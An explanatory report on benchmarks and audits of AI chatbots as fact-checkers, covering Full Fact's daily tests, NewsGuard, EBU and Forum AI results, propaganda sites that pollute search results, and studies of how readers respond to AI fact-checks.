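When asked whether Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, Grok correctly said he hadn't, but falsely added that Mamdani had accused the country of losing its moral compass. After the fact-check, Grok dropped the false quotation but wrongly said that Mamdani was not the mayor. Both answers would count as correct in a test that scored only the verdict on the ban.

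Of the 60 wrong answers given before the fact-checks were published, 54 are missing from the later list of errors, although some of the later replies may have been non-answers. The fact-checks may explain this, but chatbots' answers can also vary at random. Suppose a model answers each question correctly on a random 60% of days. If a tester repeats only the questions it first got wrong, 60% of the second answers will be right even if nobody has published a fact-check.

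Several corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is the best evidence of a real effect. Asking each question several times before publication would show how much of the improvement was chance.

### The same questions every day

Full Fact has since started a benchmark that can measure this kind of variation. Staff put the same set of questions to leading models every day and record the answers, as Full Fact explains in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Full Fact published the first results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* in October 2026, after ten weeks of testing. The test covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026). TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on what appears to be the same study, names Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

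People at Full Fact used five criteria to annotate the repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

| Criterion | What the annotators looked for |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Accurate claims that represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Good sources, stated limits and uncertainty, fact kept apart from opinion |
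| Timeliness | Current information, and a warning when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Balance on democratic questions, without spreading misinformation |

The results were better than the earlier trial might suggest. The models answered many of the questions accurately, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the central falsehood. They were weaker on facts that change, and some answers presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. These errors can mislead people about what they are entitled to.

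Several models also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ among its four nations. One such difference is that England charges for prescriptions and Wales doesn't, so a single answer for "the UK" would be wrong for one of them. Fact-checkers need to know the place as well as the date a claim refers to before they can check it.

Consistency matters more to users than it may seem. If a chatbot has an 80% chance of answering correctly each day, independent of other days, a person who asks on two days has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Most benchmarks ask each question once or a few times in a single session, so they can't detect variation from day to day. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in a handful of cases, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

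### Foreign propaganda: a better result

The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard got better results from chatbots in August 2026, when they asked popular chatbots and search engines questions based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

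The summaries' results may affect more people than the chatbots' results. Full Fact cites Google's figure of 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews, Google's version of these summaries. Many of those users typed an ordinary search and did not choose to consult an AI. The summaries may have done worse partly because a summary written for every search has to be produced quickly and at low cost, which leaves less room for a second search or a comparison of sources.

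The age of the claims probably explains much of the contrast with Full Fact's trial. A state narrative that has spread far enough to enter NewsGuard's database of false claims has probably been corrected elsewhere too. Full Fact deliberately asked its questions before its own correction existed. Glockner and colleagues found with older claims that evidence contradicting a falsehood often doesn't exist until a journalist goes looking for it.

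The two tests also used different material. Most of the errors in Full Fact's test involved images or video, which a chatbot may be unable to trace by searching for words. A propaganda narrative, such as one about a supposed petition, includes names, places and numbers that a chatbot can search for.

Finally, the NPR comparison was partly with search engines, which can challenge a claim only through the pages they rank. A chatbot can find the same misleading page and explain why it is wrong. The comparison is useful, but a chatbot could do better than a list of links and still make the errors on Full Fact's list.

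### When every question gets an answer

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they began searching the web, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025), so the increase may not mean that web search made them less reliable.

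| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Answered without repeating it | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The last two rows follow from the others. Good answers also became more common, and the false share of the questions the tools answered rose by about a third, while the false share of all questions roughly doubled. In its June 2025 audit, NewsGuard (2025) counted both non-answers and false answers as failures. By that rule, the failure rate would have fallen from 49% to 35%.

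Which measure is better depends on what users do after a chatbot declines to answer. If they go on to read a reliable news report, declining does no harm, and the rise from 18% to 35% is the figure to worry about. But if they believe the rumour anyway, declining is little better than giving a wrong answer.

For a claim that is a few hours old, the accurate answer is often that nobody knows yet. A chatbot that no longer declines to answer can still say this, but it has to detect that its search results don't settle the matter. According to the June audit, this is hard during breaking news because false claims spread widely before reporters finish their work, and are repeated so often that reliable information is hard to find. That month, 11 models failed on 40% of the test prompts.

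GPT-5.4 showed the same problem in the controlled test on health claims described earlier. With search, it answered "not enough information" less often on claims for which experts thought that was the right answer.

### How the scoring changes the result

Other large tests have used broader definitions of failure. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The German broadcaster DW reports that almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing (31%) was more common than major factual errors (20%).

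In a 2026 study by Forum AI, experts judged more than 12,500 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. An answer could fail for a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to an outlet controlled by a foreign state, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. About 90% of the answers on elections failed on at least one of these. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% had at least one factual error, so more than half of the election answers failed only because of their slant or sources.

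| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim or not answering | 40% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| EBU, October 2025 | General news questions | Any significant problem | Almost half |
| EBU, October 2025 | General news questions | A major factual error | 20% |
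| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | Error, lean or poor source | 90% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | A factual error | Nearly 36% |

The figures in this table can't be read as a trend because the tests differ in both their questions and their scoring. A long answer also has more chances to contain an error than a short one, and an answer can contain an error yet still reach the right verdict on the claim the user asked about. The NewsGuard figures are the most relevant to fact-checking, although the company describes its June audit as a red-team analysis, meaning a test designed to provoke failures.

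### False pages in the search results

A chatbot can search the web and still rely on bad evidence. In its trial, Full Fact asked one Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. The model correctly found no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing links to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact regularly debunks.

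Some of these pages come from governments. In 2026, NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president, Lai Ching-te. DeepSeek repeated the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed, citing an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Microsoft's Copilot cited an AmigoNews story that put the number at 8 million. AmigoNews belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. A user who checked one chatbot's answer against the other's would have found two outlets that seemed to agree.

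The wording of the question helps such pages rank highly. Few reliable outlets have a reason to write about a petition that never gathered those signatures, so the pages that best match the wording are the ones promoting the story.

Other operations depend on volume. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which NewsGuard believes is aimed mainly at chatbots rather than human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

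Bayes' rule shows why repetition can mislead a system that fails to recognise copies. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and a report of it is twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report changes the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or a probability of about 18%. Ten reports from people who each investigated independently would multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and raise the probability above 99%. Ten copies of a single report should leave it at 18%, but a system that treats them as separate reports will calculate the same 99%.

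Ullrich and Drchal's AVeriTeC system penalised passages that resembled ones already chosen, which should filter out exact copies. But a language model can now reword an article thousands of times at little cost, so detecting copies by their wording is not enough. A checker also has to trace each page's information to its source, as journalists trace a story to its first appearance.

Chatbots can also miss good evidence because its publisher restricts automated access, which propaganda sites have every reason to allow. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six commercial chatbots, found large differences in how often they cited the BBC. The BBC restricts such access and has threatened AI companies with legal action for copying its articles, so a chatbot whose company respects the BBC's wishes will cite it less, however good the chatbot's search is.

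The Stanford audit also found that the chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources for questions about news in other languages. English Wikipedia was the most cited source. Local reporting that refutes a local rumour may therefore never reach the model.

Limiting searches to trusted sources would keep out Sputnik and AmigoNews, but a chatbot still couldn't find a correction that nobody has written. Chatbots can also get things wrong when they use good sources. DW reports that when the BBC had four chatbots answer questions using its articles, 19% of the answers added factual errors and 13% of the quotations were altered or did not appear in the cited article.

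### What a verdict does to readers

An accurate fact-checker may still fail to improve what people believe. Matthew DeVerna, who led the PolitiFact experiment with 15 language models, had earlier tested this with three colleagues in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). More than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half true and half false. One group saw only the headlines, another also saw ChatGPT's fact-check of each one, a third could choose whether to see it, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

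ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but showing people its fact-checks did not significantly improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas showing them human-written fact-checks did.

This is partly because ChatGPT called some true headlines false, and people then believed those headlines less. The measure that matters is discernment, which is belief in true headlines minus belief in false ones. If 70% of readers believe a typical true headline and 40% believe a typical false one, discernment is 30 points. A fact-checker that lowers both figures by 10 points makes readers more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

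People also became more likely to believe false headlines when ChatGPT said it was unsure about them. This complicates the case for having chatbots admit when the facts aren't known yet. Some readers may take "unsure" to mean the claim could well be true. Chatbots might avoid this by explaining what is missing, for example that no official source has confirmed the story and that every report leads back to one anonymous post, but the experiment did not include such answers.

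Participants who chose to look at ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, although they may have differed from the other participants to begin with. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT without web search, so its error rates are out of date, but readers' responses to a confident mistake or an expression of doubt depend less on the model.

Community Notes on X offers a way to have people check a model's output before readers see it. In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs could propose notes, while human contributors continued to rate them. A note appears publicly only if contributors who have tended to disagree with each other in the past agree that it is helpful.

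*Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI-written notes can do well under this rule. The researchers had a language model combine several proposed notes on a post into new versions, then used a model trained on past ratings to choose the one most likely to win broad support. In a comparison covering 100 posts, participants preferred the chosen note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time.

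The raters were judging helpfulness, however, not accuracy. A rater who hasn't checked the facts may prefer a clear, neutral-sounding note that is wrong. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), which argues for combining AI writers with human raters, warns of this risk and of overwhelming the raters with too many notes. When a claim is new, the raters also have as little evidence as the chatbot. Requiring them to agree can hold back a doubtful note, but the original post stays visible without a note in the meantime.
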